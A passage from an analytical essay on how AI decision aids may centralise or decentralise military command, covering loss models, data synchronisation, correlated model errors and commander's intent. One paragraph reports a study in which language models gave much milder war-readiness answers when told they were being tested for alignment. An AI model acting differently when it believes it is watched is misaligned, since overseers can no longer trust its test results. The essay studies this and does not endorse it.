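**Headquarters decides.** Suppose its reports cover a share *r* of the variation in local conditions. It can't adapt to the rest, which costs 2(1 − *r*). For the part it sees, it finds the best compromise by narrowing the difference between the companies, and the remaining cost is 2*δr*/(1 + 2*δ*). Its expected loss is:

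> 2(1 − *r*) + 2*δr*/(1 + 2*δ*)

**Aligned units decide.** Each company wants to minimise the joint loss but sees only its own conditions. Its best guess is that the other company will be on the planned line, so it should move only part of the way from that line towards the position that suits its own ground. If each company goes a fraction *k* of the way, the expected loss is 2(1 − *k*)² + 2*δk*². This is lowest at *k* = 1/(1 + *δ*), where it equals 2*δ*/(1 + *δ*).

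**Narrow units decide.** Each company does exactly what suits its own ground and ignores the other. This causes no loss on local conditions, but the expected loss from the gap between the companies is 2*δ*.

| Situation | *δ* | *r* | Headquarters | Aligned units | Narrow units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose task, fair reports | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Loose task, excellent reports | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
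| Tight task, fair reports | 2 | 0.6 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| Tight task, jammed reports | 2 | 0.2 | 1.76 | 1.33 | 4.00 |

On the loose task with fair reports, local decisions work better than decisions from headquarters, even if the companies ignore each other. On the tight task, headquarters does slightly better than aligned units and much better than narrow ones. Better reporting can give headquarters a slight advantage on the loose task, and jamming can make aligned units the better choice on the tight task.

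Headquarters does better than aligned units when *r* is greater than (1 + 2*δ*)/(1 + *δ*)². For the loose task it must know 89% of local conditions, and for the tight one 56%. This agrees with the U.S. Army's practice of keeping tight control of river crossings and loosening it in a pursuit. It also suggests that AI reporting will centralise command most in tight tasks, because it can easily get headquarters past 56%, but 89% would be hard to reach with sensors in a forest.

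Shared purpose matters more here than good reports. On the tight task, aligning narrow units saves 2.67, while replacing a headquarters' jammed reports with perfect ones saves only 0.96. Once *δ* exceeds 1, a headquarters that knows nothing and orders both companies to stay on the planned line does better than two well-informed companies that ignore each other.

### What the model leaves out

The companies in the model know their own conditions perfectly, but real ones do not. If each knew only 60% of its conditions, aligned companies would lose 1.20 on the loose task, while headquarters would lose 1.10 and so should make the decision. AI that let the companies know all their conditions would cut their loss to 0.67 and move the decision down to them. Supporters of AI at the tactical edge have this effect in mind.

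The companies also can't talk to each other. If the reports that give headquarters 60% of the picture also go to both companies, aligned companies lose 1.01 on the tight task, against 1.28 for headquarters, because they have their own observations as well as everything headquarters has. When data and goals are shared, local decisions always do at least as well as central ones in this model. The case for central control therefore depends on other conditions, such as units that pursue different goals, leaders too busy to study the shared picture, or links that fail.

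The model also leaves out time. Its headquarters receives its share *r* instantly and has only two companies to think about, whereas a real one receives old reports from a dozen. The model has no enemy who reacts. Neighbouring companies often face the same enemy, so each can guess the other's situation better than the model allows. The squared terms penalise advancing too far and not advancing far enough equally, which is wrong if the company's own artillery is about to fire on the ground ahead.

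Honest reporting cannot be assumed either. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a similar organisation in which each manager favours their own division and can distort what they report. A manager who expects headquarters to impose a compromise exaggerates to pull it their way. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters adapts less to each report and managers exaggerate more. When managers talk directly to each other instead, they exaggerate less as coordination becomes more important, because they have more reason to listen to each other.

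As a result, decentralised organisations can do better even when coordination is extremely important. In the model, this holds for any finite need for coordination as long as managers give their own division no more than 17/28 (about 61%) of their concern, compared with 50% for an unbiased manager. Centralisation does better only if both the bias and the need to coordinate are large. As an example of coordination without central orders, Alonso and colleagues cite the committee that Alfred Sloan set up at General Motors in 1923, where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while each division's manager kept full control.

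Officers also exaggerate. A company commander who wants the brigade's artillery has an incentive to describe the threat as worse than it is. Automatic sensor reports make this harder, which strengthens the case for making decisions centrally, but the company commander can still influence the reports by choosing where to point the drone.

### Initiative or micromanagement

Military writers mostly reach their positions by describing how officers would behave. Jensen and Kwon imagine an infantry company in the Indo-Pacific in 2028. Algorithms use terrain, doctrine and historical cases to propose ambush sites, and the platoon leaders refine these proposals and give their own orders. Matei and Reed invent a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut who receives a single alert about a halted armoured column and requests a strike. Analysts at headquarters keep studying the larger battle and don't intervene.

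In both scenes the senior officers hold back, which the critics doubt they will do. Matei and Reed offer one measurement, from a simulation by West Point students in which AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. This shows that the whole process got faster, but not that junior officers made more of the decisions. Matei and Reed also concede that full visibility can tempt leaders "to hover over every tactical decision".

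The concern that technology could pull decisions up the chain of command predates the current AI tools. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) argue that a commander who can communicate with almost every subordinate may stop acting like a coach and start acting like a chess player. If everyone from the squad to the highest headquarters sees the same picture, senior commanders may want to direct the units themselves. Simonetti and Tripodi add that the operational level, the headquarters between national leaders and the fighting units, could be bypassed.

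Simonetti and Tripodi were writing mainly about networks. Until recently, this kind of interference was limited by a general's attention. Nobody can watch forty video feeds at once, so most companies were protected from it. AI removes that limit because it can monitor every feed and flag the one company that has left its planned route. The same software could also show the general that everything is fine, and some interventions are worth making, as with Dayan's idle brigade.

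Papers from Air University, the U.S. Air Force's school for officers, divide along similar lines. A U.S. Army reading list summarises more than a dozen of them. The pessimists describe several ways authority could drift upwards. Captain Stephanie Albanese (2025) points out that if senior commanders get the same information at the same time as people at the front, the usual reason for delegating decisions disappears. Major Salvatore Corrado (2025) describes how leaders who watch live data feel compelled to step in when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected, and subordinates then lose the habit of deciding. Captain Esther Yoon (2021) blames large central staffs, which spread responsibility so thinly that individuals avoid risk.

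Among the optimists, Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald (2025) argues that a common operational picture lets subordinates act independently because they can see how their actions fit with everyone else's. Captain Elizabeth McLamb (2020) expects AI to generate and evaluate thousands of courses of action for junior officers, but only if senior commanders explicitly delegate authority and resist using the network for central control. Majors Minnenne Holloway and Bridget Pantaleon (2024) also expect AI to help tactical units, but warn that biased data or a model whose performance drifts could damage trust between levels of command.

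Both sides of this debate expect AI to make both local decisions and central interference easier. They disagree about whether commanders will restrain themselves, and neither side has much evidence beyond experience and argument. However, *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, quotes a French Army finding that some centralising digital tools can slow, paralyse or discourage subordinates' initiative, though this finding is not specific to AI.

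*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* proposes that commanders move along a scale between central and delegated control, taking control to synchronise a complicated attack and handing it back once the situation becomes fluid. This fits the arithmetic of the two companies well, since *δ* changes during a battle. Handing control back is harder than taking it, though. If Corrado is right, officers who have been repeatedly overruled won't start using their initiative just because they are told they may. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick McLaughlin (2025), another of the Air University writers, recommends deliberately adding chaos to training so that junior leaders get used to exercising control themselves.

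### Western and Chinese command

Some analysts expect Western forces to use AI to strengthen junior leaders and China to use it to strengthen headquarters. The article in The Defence Horizon Journal argues that Western armies may be particularly well placed because of their long tradition of delegation. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Breaking Defense that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) openly worries about its lower-ranking officers. One of its "Five Incapables", an official list of shortcomings, concerns their ability to operate amid uncertainty. The PLA also serves the Communist Party rather than the state. Kevin Pollpeter of the American research institute CNA said the role of its political commissars had if anything grown under Xi Jinping.

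Chinese military writings on modern information technology strongly favour pushing authority down to the lowest levels, according to Pollpeter. Those on AI tend to describe it as a kind of chief of staff that generates options from a list of parameters and leaves the choice to the commander. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND said it was too early to tell whether these ideas influence the Chinese leadership. These assessments date from early 2024 and rest largely on what Chinese officers write, so they are weak evidence about what a Chinese battalion would do in a war.

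Democracy is also a poor explanation for delegation. Mission command came from the Prussian monarchy, and the German army continued to practise it under Hitler. Dean Cheng, a China specialist, similarly called the idea that authoritarian states can't innovate "highly ahistorical". Officers who answered Ochs's questionnaire reported that many Western headquarters delegate less than their doctrine calls for. Pressure from the enemy may matter more than tradition. Chinese doctrine aims to break the links between an opponent's headquarters and its forces, so American units may have to make decisions locally whether or not their generals want them to. An American jamming campaign would put Chinese units in the same position.

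An army that distrusts its junior officers could also give them the authority to decide, along with software that guides their decisions. In the model of Xu and colleagues, an organisation can manage with less knowledgeable juniors if AI assists them. Such an army would look decentralised because captains would choose targets and routes without calling headquarters, but whoever configured the software would have much of the real control.

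### Control through settings

Western armies could end up with the same form of control without intending to. Someone decides in advance which data a decision support system uses, what level of confidence triggers an alert, and which option appears first. If a headquarters makes these choices, it influences the decisions that units later make with the system, without sending an order.

Matei and Reed describe most of the tools that could pull decisions up the chain, though they present them as a way to support initiative. In one process they recommend, commanders and their staffs choose three to five critical questions for the software to concentrate on. Fixed rules trigger alerts for simple events, such as damage to a bridge, and people review the alerts and adjust the thresholds. A battalion commander receives one message that the main supply route is out, with a recommended alternative,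 instead of forty reports about collapsed bridges. Tactical teams see only the information that helps them act quickly within the commander's intent, while higher headquarters can see everything.

The battalion commander will usually be grateful for the single message. But the recommended route reflects someone's judgement about how to weigh speed against the risk of ambush, and the commander may not know who made that judgement, or that anyone did. If the enemy does something that none of the three to five questions covers, the screen may show nothing.

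A threshold works in a similar way. Suppose software estimates the probability *p* that an object is an enemy vehicle. The display should show the object if the expected harm from missing a real vehicle is greater than the expected harm from a false alarm. This is true when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. If the two are equally bad, the display should show everything above 50%. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, perhaps because missiles are scarce, it should show only objects above 80%. A company holding a quiet flank would choose a different threshold from a company about to lose its position, so whoever sets a single threshold for the whole brigade makes that choice for both.

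In the model of the two companies, a default is a preset value of *k*, the fraction of the way each company should go towards what its own ground calls for. On the tight task, the right value is one third. A headquarters that builds this value into the companies' software gets a loss of 1.33, compared with 4.00 for narrow units, and needs neither monitoring nor a radio link. This is the most useful form of central control, and it works better than having a jammed headquarters try to direct the companies itself.

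Companies can also follow the software's advice and do badly because its default was set for a different task. If the software still has the loose-task setting of two thirds, the loss on the tight task rises to 2.00, which is worse than direct control through jammed links. Companies that keep the cautious river-crossing setting during a pursuit lose 1.00, as much as if they had ignored each other.

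The examples a system learns from are also a setting. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to keep a living inventory of cases as data, to supply the shared reference points their argument depends on. They mention several cases that taught earlier generations of American officers what mission command means, including the German capture of the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael in 1940 and the American armoured "Thunder Run" of 2003. Both were bold attacks that worked, and software that draws mainly on cases like these may recommend bold action to a company that ought to wait. Lieutenant Colonel Eric Steele (2020), writing about swarms of flying robots, goes further and suggests that a commander could issue mission orders as pre-programmed mission profiles, which would make the settings themselves the order.

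Armies have always shaped a captain's choices long before the battle through doctrine, maps, training and rules on opening fire, and mission command depends on officers having learned to think alike. But officers know roughly what their schools taught them and can tell when it does not apply. They are much less likely to know what a threshold is set to or which cases a model was trained on. Jensen and Kwon propose teaching every soldier how data is used in AI and how an enemy might manipulate it. That would help, but a captain who understands thresholds in general still needs to know how the one in use is set and have some way to change it.

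Shared settings also make mistakes harder to notice. If two captains misjudge the ground independently, a gap opens between their companies and somebody at headquarters sees it. No gap appears when a software flaw sends both companies equally far forward. Under the formula for the joint loss, the shared error produces a smaller loss because the companies stay coordinated with each other. But it may last much longer, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it against every company in the division.

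## How can sensible local decisions add up to a fragmented force?

A force can fragment even when every company commander obeys orders, decides sensibly and wants the same result as the others. Advocates of networked forces, however, argue that units with the same map and purpose will coordinate without waiting for orders, which American writers of the late 1990s called self-synchronisation. The model of the two companies partly supports this, since aligned companies that shared all their data did at least as well as a headquarters. But real companies often lack the same map, and even those that have it may get different advice, make the same mistake or want the same guns.

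### Two maps of one battlefield

The map on a tablet is a copy of a database, and other units hold other copies. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed a limit on such systems, the CAP theorem. The letters stand for consistency (every user gets the latest entry), availability (every working device responds to requests) and partition tolerance (the system keeps running when some devices can't reach others). When the network splits, a system can't have both consistency and availability.

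Suppose Company A records a minefield while its link to Company B is down, and a soldier in B then opens the map. Because nothing from A has arrived, B's tablet can only show the old map, without the minefield, or wait for news from A. According to Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012), some designers guarantee consistency and have the system answer when it can, while others have it always answer and keep it as consistent as possible.

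A map that goes blank in every outage is not much use to a platoon leader, so a tactical tool will usually let the copies differ. An invented two-hour outage might go like this:

| Time | What happens | Company A's map | Company B's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The link between the companies fails | Same as B's | Same as A's |
| 10:20 | A finds families in a farmhouse and marks it as a no-strike site | Farmhouse protected | Farmhouse empty |
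| 10:45 | A moves a platoon into a wood | Platoon in the wood | Platoon in its old position |
| 11:10 | B's drone sees soldiers in the wood | Platoon in the wood | Possible enemy in the wood |
| 11:30 | Both companies reserve the battalion's last 40 smoke rounds | 40 rounds for A | 40 rounds for B |

At noon the link returns and the software has to reconcile the two maps. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) describes one established method. Each copy accepts new entries while the link is down, and a fixed rule then merges them so that all copies match. The farmhouse is easy to reconcile because the rule can keep every no-strike mark. For the platoon's position, the rule might keep the latest entry, which works as long as both tablets' clocks are right.

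The wood is harder to resolve because both entries are valid. Both maps now show a friendly platoon and a possible enemy in the same place, and somebody has to work out that these are the same soldiers. The battalion has also promised 80 smoke rounds when it has only 40. The merge guarantees that the two maps agree, but not that they are right, and it can't undo anything done before it. If B's captain called for mortar fire on the wood at 11:40, the correction came twenty minutes too late, even though both captains acted reasonably.

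Mismatched information of this kind contributed to an American gunship's attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people in October 2015. The U.S. military's investigation found that the crew had taken off without the no-strike list, which included the hospital, and that an electronic failure in flight then cut off the aircraft's messages and video. The crew and its controllers also made other serious mistakes.

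Copies can also become inconsistent while the network is working. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that secrecy rules and poor communications often force staff planning air strikes to edit separate copies of the target list. If someone moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it.

Supporters of self-synchronisation can reply that outages end. According to the encyclopedia entry *CAP theorem*, Brewer later called the usual summary of his idea somewhat misleading. Designers have to sacrifice consistency or availability only during a network split, and better recovery methods now give them a good deal of both. *Relay-Based Synchronization of Replicated Data Types in Opportunistic Networks* (2026) deals with devices that meet only now and then, whose copies of the data still converge as long as a chain of meetings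 connects them. A supply truck could carry updates between two companies that are keeping radio silence.

The U.S. Army is also trying to reduce the number of separate networks it has to reconcile. *New tactical comms system for US ground troops* (Terrill, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who complained of 50 years spent building "siloed networks, siloed applications". Having fewer networks helps while the links hold. But *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) quotes Andrew Metrick, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, as saying that "in places, our communications are going to break and fail". Cutting a two-hour outage to ten minutes would remove most of the mismatches in the table, but the one in the wood can become a disaster within a few minutes.

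### Different advice from the same facts

Now suppose the link holds and both companies have the same map. They are on opposite sides of a village, and each captain asks an AI assistant what to do. One assistant recommends going round the village at once, while the other recommends waiting for artillery. Either plan would work if both companies followed it. But if each captain follows their own assistant, one company ends up alone beyond the village with an open flank.

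Most studies of this problem concern large language models, which pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by putting 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, and shuffling the order of the options every time. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts, with individual models ranging from 25% (DeepSeek) to 72% (Gemini). For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

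Requiring all five answers to match is strict, and at least four matched for 67% of the prompts. The questions are also far above a captain's level. Jensen and colleagues had no human experts answer them, so we can't tell from the study whether officers would agree with each other more often.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) reports an experiment in which five models gave free-form advice in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Some of the recommended plans had little or nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could also alter the advice more than the randomness in how they generate text did.

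Those models are long out of date, but newer ones are also sensitive to wording. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high and low values of five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Adding one sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values cut the average score from 20.7 to 7.3. It also reduced the number of models influenced most by the chance of success from 17 to eight, while the other 12 were influenced most by civilian victims.

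A sentence about being tested is an unusually strong hint. Still, most organisations that use a language model give it standing instructions, which its users may never see. Two brigades could buy the same model, write slightly different instructions and get different advice without either knowing why.

Units' decisions differ more when they use different models. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, five of which were attacks on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. At least one occurred in about two-thirds of Llama's simulations, a third of GPT-4o's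 and a sixth of Gemini's.

Only the difference between Llama and Gemini in the number of attacks was too large to put down to chance. Drinkall also acknowledges that half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. For that reason, and because all three models are old, the absolute numbers mean little for any real system. The comparison between models is more useful because they all faced the same crisis.

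A company near the front that loses its link to a large model in a data centre may have to switch to a small one on a laptop. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. In urban scenarios, the three best commercial models scored between 0.71 and 0.80 out of 1 for the quality of their decisions, and the three small models scored between 0.11 and 0.16. Compressing the small models so that they ran faster and used less memory made them worse. One small model complied with the laws of war in 31% of cases before compression and in 7.5% after it.

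Three AI models did the scoring, using checklists from military lawyers, and all three were also among the nine models tested. Two of the three small models date from 2024, so today's may do better. But the newest of the three complied with the law only slightly more often than the older two, and one of the older models scored higher for its decisions. Even if the true gap is only half the measured one, the advice a company gets would change abruptly just when nobody else can see what the company is doing.

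These results do not apply to all military AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one kind of system often don't apply to another. A route planner that follows fixed rules gives two captains with the same data the same route. Tests clearly show that language models are inconsistent, but there appears to be no public account of two units colliding in a real battle because their software disagreed.

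Officers disagree too. If two captains have time to talk, they may notice that their assistants recommend different things, and the disagreement might be a useful sign that the question is hard. If they don't have time, the obvious remedy is to give every company the same model, with the same instructions and the randomness switched off.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose each of ten companies gets bad advice 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one company gets bad advice in about 40% of decisions (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but five or more get it together in only about 0.006%, or roughly one decision in 16,000. If the errors all come from a single fault in a shared model, all ten companies get bad advice together 5% of the time and none does otherwise.

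| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.40 | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies in error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one errs | 40% | 16% | 5% |
| Five or more err | 0.006% | 3.8% | 5% |
| All ten err | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.25% | 5% |

Standardising on one model leaves the average number of errors unchanged, but errors occur on fewer occasions and affect every company at once. Whether this is better depends on the task. In a river crossing, one company in the wrong place may hold up everyone, so the 5% risk with a single model is much better than the 40% risk with independent errors. A brigade on a long front can probably cover for one company's mistake but not for five, so independent errors are far safer there.

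Real models fall between the two extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model bet on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. *N* forecasters whose errors have a correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so ten copies were equivalent to only 1.4, and using 40 copies did not help. Across four families of models, the correlation fell to 0.40, which made ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

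The training that makes models helpful seems to be part of the cause. In the clearest comparison, training a model on the answers people prefer raised the correlation between its copies from 0.56 to 0.80.

The middle column of the table applies the correlation of 0.40 to the ten companies, using a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial. Mixing models cuts the risk that all ten companies err together from 5% to 0.25%, but barely changes the risk that half of them do. These figures are only illustrative, because the correlation comes from small models answering questions about common misconceptions, on which models may be especially likely to make the same mistakes.

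Better models may make even more similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. That measure probably exaggerates the similarity, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

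*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) makes a more general version of this objection. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if they are unrelated. The cause of the agreement makes little difference to a brigade whose ten companies have all attacked the same decoy, but it matters to whoever buys the software, because a second supplier won't help if the decoy can fool any model.

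Battalions may all adopt the same model without being ordered to, simply because each chooses the most accurate one available. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring method can look best to each person who uses it and still leave the group worse off than independent, less precise judgments would.

Shared error has happened in war without AI. In May 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a Yugoslav military agency. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later testified that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's correct location. Comparing the databases could not reveal the mistake because they all contained it. The claim that AI will make such failures more common in command has been argued but not shown. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence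 Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) expect shared AI systems to leave commanders less able to recognise deception and surprise, but they do not test this.

A network may also be the best defence against a common fault. The first company to see that the "tanks" on its screen are plywood can warn the other nine, and one software update can then correct all ten tablets, whereas ten different faults would each have to be found and fixed separately. This defence works only if someone looks at the target itself before firing, and automation bias makes that less likely.

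### Four companies and one battery

Some conflicts between units remain even if every map and recommendation is correct. Suppose four companies share an artillery battery that takes five minutes for an average fire mission, so it can complete 12 an hour. If each company makes two requests an hour, the battery gets eight. If requests arrive at random and missions vary randomly in length, the average time from a request to the last shell is 1/(12 − 8) of an hour, or 15 minutes.

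AI tools then help the companies find more targets, and requests rise by 38% to 11 an hour. The average time quadruples to 1/(12 − 11), or one hour. At 12 or more requests an hour, the queue keeps growing as long as the fighting lasts. Every captain is right to report the targets, and a captain who expects to wait an hour has good reason to make requests earlier and ask for more.

If the battery works faster, its ammunition becomes the shortage instead. Artillery units already report their stocks and their expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead, but according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Airspace is also limited. A battery may have to hold fire while another company's drone crosses the path of its shells, and the more drones the companies fly, the more often this happens.

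Commanders have seen this kind of shortage in war. The list of targets for American air strikes closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the report's two authors watched its commander, General Tommy Franks, become repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that had suddenly become urgent. Replacing a single target can mean finding a different aircraft, crew, escort and tanker, each already committed to another mission. It is safe to infer that faster requests from companies would make such shortages worse, because queues grow when requests arrive faster and capacity stays the same.

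AI can also help to share out limited resources. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare allocating aircraft to the work of FedEx, UPS and Amazon, whose software reschedules huge numbers of deliveries when an urgent parcel arrives. Similar software could redo an air plan in minutes and show commanders which missions would lose their aircraft. Company commanders who could all see the battery's queue might likewise hold back their less important requests without being told to, which would be self-synchronisation working well.

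The comparison with parcels is imperfect because customers pay more for faster delivery, so the company knows which parcels are urgent. The battery's software can't rank A's crossroads against B's bridge unless someone has decided which matters more. American commanders already make that decision by giving one unit priority of fires, the first claim on the guns. The faster requests come in, the more often the battery will have to rely on that decision, and the sooner the decision will be out of date.

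### Effects that no unit can see

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew over Soviet positions in eastern Cuba. Soviet officers on the island feared that its photographs would guide an American attack. They couldn't reach their commander, so they ordered a missile crew to shoot the plane down, and the pilot died. This was a sensible decision for people whose job was to protect those positions. But Moscow had not approved it, and Khrushchev was looking for a way out of the crisis. Kennedy's advisers had already planned to bomb a missile site if the Soviets shot down a U-2, though Kennedy chose to wait.

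Local escalation has happened among humans with ordinary radios, and an AI tool might make it more likely by presenting a target as urgent based only on local data. If a drone team across a river is shelling a company, the software may well rank it as the greatest threat in range, even though it has no data showing that the river is a ceasefire line or that the drone team includes advisers from another country.

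Tests of AI models provide only indirect evidence on this. In Drinkall's simulations, the expected number of civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target (such as a power station) rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Jensen and colleagues found that no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers about escalation, but models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. In both studies, the models advised or played whole countries and had a description of the political situation. The results therefore concern willingness to escalate when the political situation is known, which is a different problem from a unit acting without that knowledge.

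The closest tactical evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found that small models often approved attacks on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Across all nine models tested, most violations happened because the model failed to identify that a legal limit applied. Far fewer happened after the model had identified the limit. A model that misses a hospital in a scenario description is unlikely to infer a ceasefire that the description leaves out.

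Supporters of networked units have perhaps their best reply here, because a political limit is usually short, applies to everyone and changes much less often than a platoon's position. A headquarters can draw a ceasefire line on every tablet in a division within seconds, and the software can exclude targets beyond it. The officers in Cuba had no such tool. But somebody has to foresee the limit before the software can enforce it, and the update has to arrive. If the ceasefire began at eleven, a company that had lost its link at ten would still have the drone team at the top of its list.

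## How well do subordinates understand a commander's intent?

A company that has lost its communications link has little to go on except the higher commander's intent. Its captain must work out from a few sentences what that commander would want in a situation neither of them expected. Such situations are common wherever people follow plans. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a field study of technicians working with an expert system, in which the correct solution departed from the prescribed procedure in 78% of cases. Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army officer who taught at West Point, and David Woods of Ohio State University worked with four active-duty battalions to find out how company commanders respond when a battle plan no longer fits the situation.

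### Four battalions, 32 decisions

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff spent a week writing a full battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The company commanders thought they were practising writing orders. The battalion commanders knew that the research was about intent, so they had good reason to state theirs carefully.

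The researchers then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the companies from completing their mission, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the companies completed their mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The researchers made sure the intent statement contained enough information to guide a response to both.

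The battalion commanders first said how they expected their company commanders to respond. Each company commander then reasoned aloud on video about what to do. The battalion commanders watched the videos and judged whether each response matched their intent. There were 32 episodes, with two reports for each of the 16 company commanders.

| Result | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander saw no match | 15 | 47% |
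| The response matched only by coincidence | 3 | 9% |
| The battalion commander accepted a substantially different response | 3 | 9% |
| The response matched | 11 | 34% |

The battalion commanders counted 17 matches, or 53%. The researchers removed six. In three, the company commander stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because of a misreading of the situation. In the other three, the battalion commander approved a different action because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

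Company commanders who succeeded began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's order and its intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before moving. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent. Some refused to act without more information, and others ignored the report's information about the enemy. Some kept to their assigned task while an event in a neighbouring company's area put the battalion's purpose at risk. One ordered a move that the company had no time to finish, and the enemy would have hit it in the flank.

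That last mistake has little to do with intent. The officer may have understood what the battalion commander wanted and got only the timing wrong, an error that a route planner on a tablet would have detected. The 34% therefore measures tactical skill as well as understanding, and AI tools could plausibly raise it without improving anyone's grasp of intent.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck saw no sign that those who had served longer did better. With only 16 officers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support the assumption that shared understanding develops on its own over time.

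### What counts as a match

Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, raises a good objection to the strict figure of 34%. The battalion commanders compared each response with their own solution, but mission command requires only that a response fall within the intent. If the intent is to keep the enemy away from a bridge, a company might do so from the ridge or from the river bank, and a commander who had pictured the ridge could still be content with the river bank. Some of the 15 rejected responses may therefore have fallen within the intent. Stewart thinks the design reflects an American habit of treating intent as a route to one particular solution, whereas British officers treat it as a boundary.

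On this view, the three responses along "the right lines" should count as successes, but the three lucky ones should not. That gives 14 out of 32, or 44%, which is probably the fairest single figure, though the true share of acceptable responses could be higher.

The sample is also small. Even if all 32 episodes were independent, a result of 11 would be compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 52%. The episodes were not independent, because they came from 16 officers under four commanders, so the real uncertainty is larger. The study also lacks a baseline. Former battalion commanders watched the videos as neutral observers, but Shattuck and Woods do not report how often these observers would have chosen the same action as the battalion commander. If, for example, two experienced lieutenant colonels agree only 60% of the time, a captain's 44% is fairly good.

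### What commanders write

Subordinates may misunderstand a commander's intent partly because some intent statements are too long to remember under fire. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 statements from the U.S. Army in the early 1990s and found that they ranged from 21 to 484 words.

Klein also sorted the contents of 35 statements of intent from brigade and battalion exercises. According to Stewart, 34 described the desired outcome, but only eight explained the operation's higher-level goals. Details of the plan took up more than a third of the text, although the plan already appears elsewhere in the order. The exercises did not simulate a division or corps, so the officers may have had no higher-level goals to pass on. But if the pattern is typical, many company commanders had to guess those goals, which are the part of the intent that matters most once the plan has failed.

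Shattuck describes a brigade commander who was proud of a long written statement, most of which told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked for clarification, the brigade commander replied in frustration that if the battalion failed, another task force would not get through. Shattuck thought this spoken answer was much clearer than the written statement.

Officers also differ in what they look for in an order, so two of them could prioritize different parts of the same one. Stewart reports a survey in which 30 British and 30 American officers chose what mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80% of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, 40% chose the intent and about 30% chose the task.

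### Confidence without understanding

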